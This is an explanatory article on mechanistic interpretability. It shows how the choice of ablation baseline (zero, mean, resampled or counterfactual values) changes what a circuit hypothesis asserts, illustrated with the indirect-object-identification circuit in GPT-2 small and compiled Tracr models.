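# How the choice of ablation baseline changes what a circuit hypothesis asserts

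## What is a circuit hypothesis, and how does ablation test it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network do to turn input into output. One common result is a circuit, a small portion of the network that they hold responsible for one behaviour. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that a named set of components and connections produces the behaviour on a stated set of inputs and, often implicitly, that the rest of the network does not matter for that behaviour. Researchers test this by ablation, which means running the network, replacing the values that some of its parts compute, and checking whether the behaviour survives. The baseline is the rule that supplies the replacement values.

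In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a hypothetical circuit in a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position where the model is processing "Peace", a single neuron responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely, and everything else doesn't matter. They note that real circuits are much messier. Even in this toy example, though, it is hard to say exactly what "everything else doesn't matter" means, and this is the part of the hypothesis whose meaning changes with the ablation baseline.

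### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. The sequence of values that this vector takes from layer to layer is the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and every later component reads from it and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself.

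Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including it, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head takes from each position and how it writes the result. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add, so an experimenter can replace one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer.

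Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the representation at each position separately. In early interpretability work, Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLP layers than with attention heads, and many published circuits consist mainly of heads.

An activation is any intermediate value the model computes during a run, such as the output of one head at one position. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one unnormalised score for each token in its vocabulary. The prediction depends only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Mary" is 2 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" e² (about 7.4) times the probability of "John".

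Every component adds its output to a shared stream, so a head's output can reach any later component directly, even several layers on. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore describe the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one node's output can contribute to another. A circuit is a sparse subgraph, and its complement is the rest of the graph. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use "the circuit hypothesis" more broadly, to mean the idea that small subnetworks carry out most of what a language model can do. A particular circuit hypothesis names the components involved, which makes it narrower and easier to refute.

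### Mary, John and the 26 heads

The circuit that researchers have re-examined most often comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how the model correctly completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 English first names, putting the two names in either order. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the recipient's name above the giver's 99.3% of the time, although it gave the recipient's name an average probability of only 49%.

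"Interpretability in the Wild" explains the model's behavior in three steps: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. It then assigns each step to a group of attention heads.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this token has appeared before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token of the prompt. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and change the queries of the name mover heads, so that these attend less to either "John".
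- Name mover heads also act at the last token. They attend to the names earlier in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the prediction, which, with "John" suppressed, is mostly "Mary".

The circuit has four more groups. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the duplication signal by another route, negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over the copying when an experimenter disables the regular name movers. In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The hypothesis also specifies the token positions at which each head matters, and the circuit includes 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

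Direct evidence about single heads supports part of the hypothesis. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through a name mover's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

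Other parts turned out to be too coarse. "Suppress the repeated name" covered two mechanisms, avoiding the word "John" and avoiding the position where the first "John" stood. The S-inhibition heads carry both signals. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the name was changed, the position swapped, or both. They estimated that position contributes about 2.31 to the gap between the two names' logits and the name itself about 0.99.

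Testing the circuit as a whole required sentences with the task removed. These sentences, called ABC prompts, fill the same templates with three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so there is no repeated name to suppress and no single right answer. The sentence is still grammatical, and a name still fits at the end.

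### The test as a formula

Miller and colleagues write the ablation of everything outside a circuit C like this:

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside C

M is the full model, x is the clean input (the prompt on which we want to explain the behaviour), ã is the value that replaces a, and F is the resulting model. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, where it marks an intervention rather than an observation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the operation as surgery on a model. The experimenter deletes the rule that normally sets a variable and assigns its value by hand. This cuts every arrow into the variable but leaves the arrows out of it in place.

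To test the IOI circuit, the experimenter runs GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John prompt, adding ã to the residual stream in place of the output of each head outside the circuit. The heads inside the circuit compute normally, but their outputs can also change because their input now contains the replacements. The experimenter then reads off the logits.

The formula does not define an experiment until ã is specified. Li and Subramani set the ablated activations to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses nearly the same expression but replaces them with their average over a dataset. Both choices are legitimate, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same circuit. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) make the choice part of their definitions in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They evaluate a circuit together with a "patching setting", which specifies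 both the activations to replace and the source of the new values.

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in an ablation test, one of which is the replacement value. The others are how finely to divide the model, whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection, which token positions to change, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it in a run on a different prompt, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

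The last of those choices determines whether the experiment tests the circuit's necessity or its sufficiency. If the experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the complement running, the behaviour should collapse, which would show that the circuit is necessary. In the formula above, the experimenter instead ablates the complement and leaves the circuit running. The behaviour should then survive, which would show that the circuit is sufficient.

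### How much of the behaviour survives

"Survive" needs a number. For IOI the usual one is logit difference recovered, the ablated model's preference for the right name over the wrong one as a percentage of the full model's:

(F(x, right) − F(x, wrong)) / (M(x, right) − M(x, wrong)) × 100

where F(x, right) is the logit that the ablated model gives to the right answer, and so on. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 16 and "John" 12, a difference of 4, and the ablated model gives them 14.5 and 11.5. The difference has shrunk to 3, so the circuit recovers 75%. A score of 0% would mean that the ablated model had no preference between the two names. A negative score would mean that it preferred "John", and a score above 100% that it favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

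Logit difference recovered depends only on the logits of the two names. If an ablation lowered both by 5, the score would still be 100%, even though the model might well predict "the" instead of any name. The metric is therefore poor at detecting damage to whatever makes the model produce a name at all, regardless of the baseline.

The percentage for a set of prompts also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose that on a second prompt the full model's difference is 1 and the ablated model's is 1.5. Averaging the differences first and then dividing gives 4.5 / 5, or 90%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives the mean of 75% and 150%, or 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit, with a few individual prompts in the tens of thousands of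 percent. One would expect percentages that large when the full model barely prefers either name, because the divisor is then close to zero.

In the original test, Wang and colleagues kept the output of each of the circuit's 26 heads only at the positions where their account gives it a role. They replaced every other head output, nearly all of the total, with its average over ABC prompts. They averaged within each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. The ablated model's was 0.46 lower, or 13%, so the circuit recovered 87%. For a prompt with exactly the average difference, the odds in favour of the right name fall from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

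This is a strong result for so small a share of the heads, but it covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers, embeddings and normalisation steps running as usual, so "the rest of the network" here means only the other attention heads. When they separately knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1 and the model preferred the wrong name.

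The percentage also doesn't uniquely identify these 26 heads. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, fell short of the full model by only 0.1, recovering about 97%. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it matched the full model's behaviour more closely when they knocked out further heads, at random or a whole group at a time. A search for the most damaging combinations of heads found similarly large discrepancies in both circuits.

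The meaning of the claim that scored 87% is still unsettled. Whether part of a network matters depends on the alternative state it is compared with, so a reader who naturally infers that the heads left out of the three-step explanation don't matter still needs to know what the comparison is. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two will find the components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden. It will miss any component that detects a political leader, or that determines that the answer is a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

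The same could hold in GPT-2 small. A head outside the 26 might signal, on every one of the templates, that a name comes next. Its average activation over ABC prompts would contain that signal too, so replacing its activation with the average would preserve the signal and make the head appear irrelevant. Replacing it with zeros would remove the signal. Zhang and colleagues re-tested the 26 heads with a somewhat different score and got 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with activations from individual ABC prompts. The written explanation was the same in both tests. It states, or at least implies, that the other heads do not matter, but it does not specify the baseline.

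## What does each baseline remove, and what does it leave in place?

A transformer has no null value for a component's output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that anyone who ablates a component must replace its output with some other value. Later layers process that value as if the component had computed it.

### Five replacement rules

Let a(x) be a component's activation on the clean input x, and ã the value that replaces it. Let D be the distribution of reference inputs, and π a rule that turns each prompt into a matched counterfactual, for example by changing only the names.

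- Zero ablation: ã = 0.
- Mean ablation: ã = E[a(x′)], the average over reference inputs x′ from D.
- Marginal resample ablation: ã = a(x′), where x′ is a single random draw from D that takes no account of x.
- Paired resample ablation: ã = a(π(x)), the activation on the clean prompt's own counterfactual.
- Counterfactual-mean ablation: ã = E[a(π(x′))], the average over the counterfactuals of all the prompts in D.

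Li and Janson (2024) define all five in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, although they call paired resampling "counterfactual ablation". In the original IOI test, Wang and colleagues used a counterfactual mean, averaging over ABC prompts rather than IOI prompts. Some researchers instead add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, which corrupts the clean input without substituting another.

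Papers use the name "resample ablation" for different operations, so two papers that report a "resample" score for the same circuit may have tested different claims. Li and Janson mean the independent draw. Miller and colleagues use the phrase interchangeably with activation patching, where the new activation typically comes from a corrupted prompt with the same structure as the clean one. Li and Subramani define it as replacing an activation with its value on the input's paired counterfactual. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one activation at random from all the token positions in a pool of 96 IOI prompts, so a head's output at the end of one sentence can be replaced by its output in the middle of another.

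### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the clean input, and partial if it can depend on that input. Zero, mean, counterfactual-mean and marginal resample ablation are all total in their pure forms. After a total ablation, the ablated component passes no information about the current prompt to the rest of the network.

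Paired resampling is a partial ablation, because π builds the counterfactual from the clean prompt. If π changes only the names in the Mary-and-John sentence, both versions have the same verb, object and length, so a head that passes on the verb will still pass on the correct one after the ablation. Researchers often want this, since the matched prompt is meant to remove only the names. But Li and Janson stress that the method removes less information than a total ablation. They also argue that the surviving information may help with the task, and that designing π takes human judgement for every new task.

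An ablation that looks total can accidentally be partial. Li and Janson compute averages separately at each token position, but the IOI prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt has a token at the final position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. They avoid this by pooling every position beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Wang and colleagues' ablation was also slightly partial by this definition, because they averaged within each sentence template, so the replacement still carried information about which template the prompt came from.

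Marginal resampling has a related problem when the randomly drawn prompt is longer or shorter than the clean one, because their positions then don't correspond. Li and Janson truncate longer prompts to the clean prompt's length and pad shorter ones on the left. After truncation, the activation at the clean prompt's last token may be replaced with one from partway through the other sentence. Matched prompts of equal length avoid this problem.

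### The constant part and the varying part

If μ is the component's average activation over the reference inputs, any single activation a is μ plus a deviation, a − μ. Since μ is the same for every input, only the deviation varies between inputs.

Zero ablation removes both μ, the average activation on the task prompts, and the input's deviation from it. Mean ablation removes the deviation and keeps μ. Marginal resampling also keeps μ, but replaces the deviation with that of another input chosen at random. Paired resampling replaces the deviation with that of the matched counterfactual. Ablating to a counterfactual mean removes the deviation and replaces μ with the average activation on the prompts' counterfactuals.

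Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the distribution and preserve information that is constant across it. In a language model, this lets a researcher study one narrow task and ignore, for example, general grammar processing. The "a name comes next" signal imagined earlier is constant, provided that the reference inputs also call for a name.

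For example, suppose a is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. Then μ is 5, the deviation is −1 or +1, and the variance σ² is 1. For paired resampling, suppose each input where a is 4 has a counterfactual where a is 6, and vice versa. The damage is the mean squared difference between the ablated and full outputs, taken over all inputs.

| Component | Zero | Mean | Marginal resample | Paired resample |
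|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is 4 or 6, output is a | 26 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| a is always 5, output is a | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a is 4 or 6, output is (a − 5)² | 576 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the component whose output is a, zero ablation makes an error of 4 or 6, so its mean squared error is (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Mean ablation is always off by 1, so its mean squared error is 1. Marginal resampling draws the right value half of the time and is off by 2 otherwise, which gives a mean squared error of 2. Paired resampling is always off by 2, which gives 4.

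In general, for an output equal to a, these errors are μ² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for marginal resampling. If the counterfactual activations have the same mean and variance as the clean ones, paired resampling gives 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a prompt's activation and its counterfactual's. The example has ρ = −1, where this error is largest. When ρ is above one half, paired resampling gives a smaller error than mean ablation.

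Real counterfactuals seem to be of this gentler kind. Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in the prediction by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The average was 0.058 under zero ablation, 0.056 under marginal resampling, about 0.041 under both kinds of mean, and 0.030 under paired resampling. The table uses squared error, so only the order can be compared with it. Zero ablation, marginal resampling and the mean come in the order the formulas predict. Paired resampling is more harmful than the mean in the table but less harmful here, presumably because the counterfactuals changed only the names and most activations hardly moved.

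The component that always outputs 5 shows up only under zero ablation. This result depends on an arbitrary choice of origin, so it doesn't show that zero ablation is the more thorough test. Suppose someone rewrites the network so that the component outputs a − 5 instead of a, and the next layer adds the 5 back. The rewritten network computes the same function on every input, but the zero-ablation error for this component falls from 25 to 0. For the component that outputs 4 or 6, the same change reduces the error from 26 to 1. The mean and resample errors stay the same. Li and Subramani, who use zero ablation in their main experiments, accept that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

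Later layers may still depend on the constant, and nothing else in the trained network supplies the 5. A researcher who wants to know whether a component can be deleted outright, say to make the model smaller, needs to include that dependence, but it probably isn't needed to explain how the model tells Mary from John.

For the component with output (a − 5)², a is either 4 or 6, so the output is always 1. Either kind of resampling leaves the output at 1, and the component passes. Mean ablation replaces a with 5, which changes the output to 0, and the component fails. The later computation uses only the distance of a from 5, so it is true that it makes no difference which of its usual values the component takes. It is false that the average, which the component never produces, would do as well.

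Zero is also a value that the component never produces, and it is much further from the usual values, which explains the 576. Replacing the component's output with a constant 4 or a constant 6 would have done no harm. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error. Otherwise the mean can be arbitrarily bad, so they propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that minimizes the loss.

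### The effect on an average score

Most circuit scores average a signed quantity such as the logit difference, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas squared error counts both. Each baseline's effect on the average therefore matters too.

All of these methods write some value v over an activation, which is how Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat them. Let F(x, v) be the model's score on prompt x with v written in. Let g be the gradient, meaning the slope of that score at the component's real activation. If the change is small, the ablation removes approximately

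F(x, a) − F(x, v) ≈ g · (a − v)

from the score on that prompt. Averaging over prompts, and using the fact that E[g·a] equals E[g]·μ + Cov(g, a), gives:

- zero ablation: E[g·a] = E[g]·μ + Cov(g, a)
- mean ablation: E[g·(a − μ)] = Cov(g, a)
- marginal resampling: E[g·a] − E[g]·E[a′] = Cov(g, a), where a′ is the activation on the random draw and is independent of g

The term E[g]·μ is the contribution of the average activation. The covariance is positive when the component tends to be more active on the prompts where activity raises the score more. To first order, mean ablation and marginal resampling have the same effect on an average score, and zero ablation also removes the contribution of the average activation. Paired resampling removes E[g·(a − ã)], which equals Cov(g, a) − Cov(g, ã) if the counterfactual activations have the same mean.

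In the example with output a, the slope is 1 on every input, so the covariance is zero. Zero ablation lowers the average output by 5. Mean ablation and marginal resampling introduce errors in individual outputs, but the errors cancel, so the average doesn't change.

A logit difference avoids this cancellation, since the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the component adds its activation a to Mary's lead over John, and a is 6 when "Mary" is right and 4 when "John" is right. The slope of the score (right name minus wrong name) is then +1 on the Mary prompts and −1 on the John prompts, so the average slope is 0 and the covariance is 1. Zero ablation, mean ablation and marginal resampling all lower the average score by 1, because a constant push towards Mary helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half. Swapping in the opposite prompt's value lowers it by 2.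 So when the prompts are balanced, the average score may not reveal the difference between zero and mean ablation, at least while the first-order approximation holds.

Curvature separates the mean from resampling. Suppose that the score is a curved function of v with a constant second derivative h. Expanding around μ and averaging over the random draw a′ gives

E[F(x, a′)] = F(x, μ) + hσ²/2

since the deviations average to zero and their squares average to σ². F(x, μ) is the score under mean ablation, so resampling adds hσ²/2 to it. For the output (a − 5)², h is 2 and σ² is 1, and the formula predicts a difference of 1. That is correct, since the output is 0 under mean ablation and 1 under resampling.

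The same function shows that the first-order rule can be badly wrong. Its slope is −2 at 4 and +2 at 6, so the average slope is 0 and the covariance is 2. The rule therefore predicts that zero ablation, mean ablation and marginal resampling will each lower the average output by 2. Mean ablation actually lowers it by 1, resampling leaves it unchanged, and zero ablation raises it by 24. The rule omits the curvature term, which is h/2 times the average squared change in the activation. This term is 1 for mean ablation, 2 for resampling and 26 for zero ablation. It grows with the size of the change, and zero ablation often makes the largest change.

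Curvature is one possible explanation for the gap between averages and individual activations in Zhang and colleagues' re-test of the IOI circuit, but their scores don't separate its effect from other causes.

### How large the two terms are in trained models

We learn little from the first-order split until someone measures it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured it for sparse autoencoder latents. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. Each direction, called a latent, has its own activation, which for most latents is zero most of the time.

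Guo and colleagues used the log-probability of the correct answer as the score. They proved that the first-order effect of zero-ablating a latent is a mean-activation term plus a covariance term, and that replacing the latent with a fixed mean leaves the covariance term unchanged. These are the two terms derived above, summed over token positions. They then estimated both terms for one latent and one task at a time in four language models, on tasks such as naming capitals, simple addition and IOI.

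| Zero ablation of a latent | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Covariance term larger than mean term | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| Covariance term reverses the sign of the effect | 26% | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Median share of the covariance term | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The share is the covariance term's size divided by the combined size of both terms. Neither term is negligible. They are about equally large in GPT-2, while in the three bigger models the mean term, which an exact mean ablation would leave in place, is usually larger. Zero and mean ablation should therefore give noticeably different estimates of the effect's size for many of these latents, and different estimates of its direction for some.

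The covariance term can be this large because latents fire rarely. At a single token position, ignoring sign, the ratio of the covariance term to the mean term is the correlation between activation and slope times the relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of each. A latent that fires at 10 on a tenth of prompts and is 0 on the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so its relative spread is 3. The component that alternates between 4 and 6 has a relative spread of 0.2. For a component that is always active at a similar level, the mean term should dominate, and zero ablation should mostly measure that term.

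These proportions are rough. The individual covariance estimates are noisy, and after correction for multiple testing Guo and colleagues could distinguish only 27 of 227 from zero in Gemma-2-2B and 58 of 447 in Gemma-2-9B. They also computed the terms within groups of prompts that share a task, a correct answer and a length, so a latent that fires equally on every prompt with the answer "Turkish" counts entirely towards the mean term, even though its activation would vary across prompts with different answers. The proportions also depend on how the latents are selected. When Guo and colleagues instead chose from latents that fire at the final token on at least 10% of prompts, the covariance term was the larger one in only 3% to 4% of cases in the two Gemma models. These measurements also don't cover attention heads, which are the usual parts of a circuit.

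In theory, the mean term should vanish under mean ablation. It didn't in their data, where the covariance term was the larger of the two in only 22% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. The mean term remained because they took each reference mean from a separate set of prompts and averaged it over the whole task, but measured the effect within the smaller groups. This leaves a term E[g]·(μ − r), where r is the value written in and μ is the true average on the tested prompts. Mean ablation removes only the deviation if the experimenter averages over the same population that the test uses. With a counterfactual mean, the experimenter deliberately averages over a different population.

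The first-order approximation held up fairly well for single latents. The gradient on each prompt correctly predicted the sign of zero ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases. The correlation between predicted and real effects was above 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models. The approximation was less accurate for bigger changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed the activation along a latent's direction by five times that latent's maximum, the prediction was wrong by more than half its size for most of the latents in the table. A circuit test overwrites nearly the whole complement at once, so the formulas are a better guide to what a baseline does to one component than to the score of an entire circuit.

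### What "does not matter" asserts

Take a head outside a proposed circuit and suppose that the behaviour survives its ablation. The claim that this supports depends on the baseline.

- Zero ablation: the network behaves the same when this head contributes nothing whatever, including anything it normally adds on every input.
- Mean ablation: the network behaves the same when this head gives one fixed, average output on every prompt. That average may still be indispensable.
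- Counterfactual-mean ablation: the head's average output on the counterfactual prompts is good enough. A head that signals "some name occurs twice" on every IOI prompt and never on an ABC prompt would fail here, although it could pass with an average over IOI prompts.
- Marginal resample ablation: the head's output on any other reference input would serve equally well. It may have to produce one of its usual outputs, but that output needn't fit the current prompt.
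- Paired resample ablation: whatever this head does differently on the prompt and on its counterfactual is unnecessary. The test is silent about everything the head does in the same way on both.

These baselines can't be ranked in general from strong to weak with zero ablation at the top, because networks aren't linear. Suppose that a is 4 or 6 as before, and that the output is 1 unless the activation is exactly 5, when it is 0. This component passes under zero ablation and both kinds of resampling but fails under mean ablation. The ranking would be at least partly right if the output depended linearly on the activation, with the same slope on every prompt. A component that passed under zero ablation on every prompt would then also pass under mean ablation and marginal resampling.

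## How do the reference inputs decide what the circuit has to explain?

Four of the five baselines take their replacement values from other inputs, called reference inputs. The experimenter's choice of these inputs can matter as much as whether their activations are averaged or sampled. The ablation preserves whatever the reference inputs have in common with the clean input, so the circuit doesn't have to explain it.

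We can write a prompt as a pair (s, t), where s is what the clean prompt shares with the reference inputs and t is what differs. For the Mary-and-John sentences with ABC prompts as reference, s includes the sentence template and t includes the names. A component outside the circuit normally outputs a(s, t). Resampling replaces this with a(s, t′), and mean ablation replaces it with the average of a(s, t′) over the reference values t′. If the component responds only to s, both replacements equal its original output, so ablating it changes nothing. It can therefore stay outside the circuit even if the behaviour depends on its output.

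The rule is exact only for components like this one. Suppose instead that another component outputs 1 when s and t match and 0 when they don't, where s and t are each 0 or 1. If t′ is 0 or 1 equally often, the mean output is 0.5 whatever s is, so it carries no information about s, even though every reference input shares s.

Mean ablation preserves only what all the reference inputs have in common, while paired resampling preserves whatever each prompt shares with its own partner. For example, if some prompts mention a store and others a hospital, resampling from a partner with different names but the same location preserves the location, while averaging over both kinds of prompt blurs it.

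### A compiled model with a known answer

This rule is hard to check in a trained language model because nobody knows the right circuit in advance. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a network's weights. The network runs the program exactly, so we can tell what each connection is for.

One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. It has two layers with one attention head each, but the program doesn't use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP. The four remaining parts are the input, the first layer's MLP, the second layer's head and the output.

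The head receives one connection straight from the input and another from the MLP. Miller and colleagues inspected the program and found that the head uses only the token positions from the direct connection. Information about which letters are "x" must therefore reach the head through the MLP. The head presumably uses the positions to select which letters to average, since it should include only those up to the current one.

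Take z, w, w, y, x as the reference input, and ablate one connection at a time.

- Resample the direct connection. The head now receives the wrong letters through it, which it ignores, along with positions 1 to 5, which are the same as before. The output doesn't change, so the connection is not part of the circuit.
- Set the direct connection to zero. The positions disappear and the head can no longer do its job, so the connection is part of the circuit.
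- Resample the connection from the MLP. The head now receives information about a sequence whose only "x" comes last, so it should output 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5. This connection is part of the circuit under resampling, and zero ablation would also destroy what it carries.

So the same network, program and prompts have two correct circuits, depending on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. We can't determine that from the program alone.

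### Marking an algorithm against a fixed answer

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the same compiled models to compare three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which the paper introduced, works backwards from the output and removes every connection whose replacement changes the result by less than a threshold. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can replace while keeping the output close to the full model's. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much damage replacing each component would do, and ranks the components by that estimate.

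They measured how well each algorithm separated the connections in the known circuit from all the others. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a random ranking would get about 0.5. For X-Proportion the scores were:

| Algorithm | Activations from other inputs | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 |

In Miller and colleagues' main experiments, which used resampling (replacing activations with those from other inputs), all three algorithms seemed to fail on a very simple network. The researchers traced the failure to the answer key, which listed the connections that are necessary under zero ablation, including the positional one, while the algorithms were searching for those that are necessary under resampling. When the researchers replaced the key with the circuit that resampling requires, all three algorithms recovered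 it perfectly, both in X-Proportion and in a second compiled model that reverses a list.

The baseline explains only part of the improvement. Subnetwork Probing and HISP originally replaced whole components, although the key listed connections. Miller and colleagues also adapted both methods to work on connections. The original mismatch may also be why neither method reached 1.000 in the table with zero ablation. ACDC gives a cleaner comparison because it had always tested connections. It scored perfectly when it used the same ablation as the key, whether zero or resampling, and poorly when the two differed.

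Conmy and colleagues noticed that components depending only on position don't show up under resampling, and they report randomising the positional information in their reference inputs to fix this. By the shared-information rule, that should have brought the positional connection back into the circuit. But the scores with other inputs' activations were low anyway, and it isn't clear why.

A benchmark's answer key depends on a baseline, even if nobody writes the baseline down. An algorithm that uses resampling is right to leave out the positional connection, but the original key counts the omission as an error. Worse, a developer who tuned the algorithm to score well on that key would be tuning it to keep a connection that its own resampling test shows to be unnecessary.

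The same problem may affect benchmarks built on language models, where the answer keys are circuits that earlier researchers found by hand. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC replace activations with zeros instead of activations from other inputs, its score fell from 0.869 to 0.539 on the IOI circuit and from 0.853 to 0.701 on a circuit for comparing years. Researchers had established both circuits using activations from other prompts, so a mismatch in baselines would explain the drop. But zero ablation may also be a worse way to search a trained network, and we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right. A benchmark could avoid the ambiguity by publishing the baseline and reference inputs with each answer.

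### Is choosing to output a name part of the task?

Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for IOI. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who want to know how the model selects the right name, given that it will output one.

This is useful advice, but mean ablation has that effect only because a name comes next in all the reference inputs. Suppose a head outputs 1 whenever a name comes next and 0 otherwise, and names come next at 2% of the positions in ordinary web text. The head's average output over web text is then 0.02, and replacing its output with that average removes 98% of the signal. For this head, ablating with the web-text mean is almost the same as zero ablation and very different from ablating with the mean over ABC prompts. Web-text mean ablation and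 zero ablation still differ for any component that outputs much the same thing on all text, because the web-text mean preserves that output and zero ablation removes it.

A third possible reference set is the IOI prompts themselves. Wang and colleagues rejected them because the average activations over these prompts would preserve too much information, including that a name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

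| Signal from an excluded component | Mean over ABC prompts | Mean over IOI prompts | Mean over web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | kept | kept | mostly removed |
| Some name has occurred twice | removed | kept | mostly removed |
| The repeated name is "John" | removed | mostly removed | mostly removed |

The amount the circuit has to explain differs between columns. With IOI prompts as reference, a circuit could pass without any heads that detect repetition, as long as it still identified which name was repeated.

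Logit difference doesn't change when a mechanism raises both names' logits equally, so to bring the "name comes next" mechanism into the circuit, a researcher also needs a different metric, such as the probability of the correct name.

Some researchers use the rule to keep their circuits small. One researcher built circuits in Gemma, Google's family of open language models, from sparse autoencoder latents, and one of the tasks involved Python code. Some latents fire on every prompt in that task and signal only that the text is Python. Mean ablation preserves their activity, so the circuits could leave them out and contain only latents whose activity differs between examples. With zero ablation, the researcher would have had to include every latent that any part of the task needed, including many of no particular interest.

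The resulting circuit explains how the model handles these prompts given that it has recognised Python. If the researcher added English prompts to the reference set, the "is Python" signal would vary, and the circuit might then have to include the latents that carry it.

### What goes into an average

Even with a fixed set of reference prompts, the experimenter has to decide which activations to average together. In X-Proportion, a separate average for each position preserves the positional information, because the positions are the same in every input. One average pooled over all positions would give every position the same value. This would remove the positional information the head needs, so the circuit would have to include the direct connection from the input again.

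Wang and colleagues took averages within each sentence template. These averages also preserve each token's grammatical role, so a circuit can pass their test without explaining how the model tracks subjects, verbs and objects.

The circuit's score also depends on how many prompts are averaged. According to Miller and colleagues, the original test used around seven ABC prompts per template. They found that the score rose steadily as the set grew.

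A plausible reason is sampling error. An average of n independent activations equals the true mean μ plus an error with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single activation. Replacing an activation with this average is marginal resampling when n = 1 and approaches exact mean ablation as n grows. For a component whose output is its activation, the mean squared error is σ²(1 + 1/n), which is 2σ² for one prompt and about 1.14σ² for seven. An average over a few prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them.

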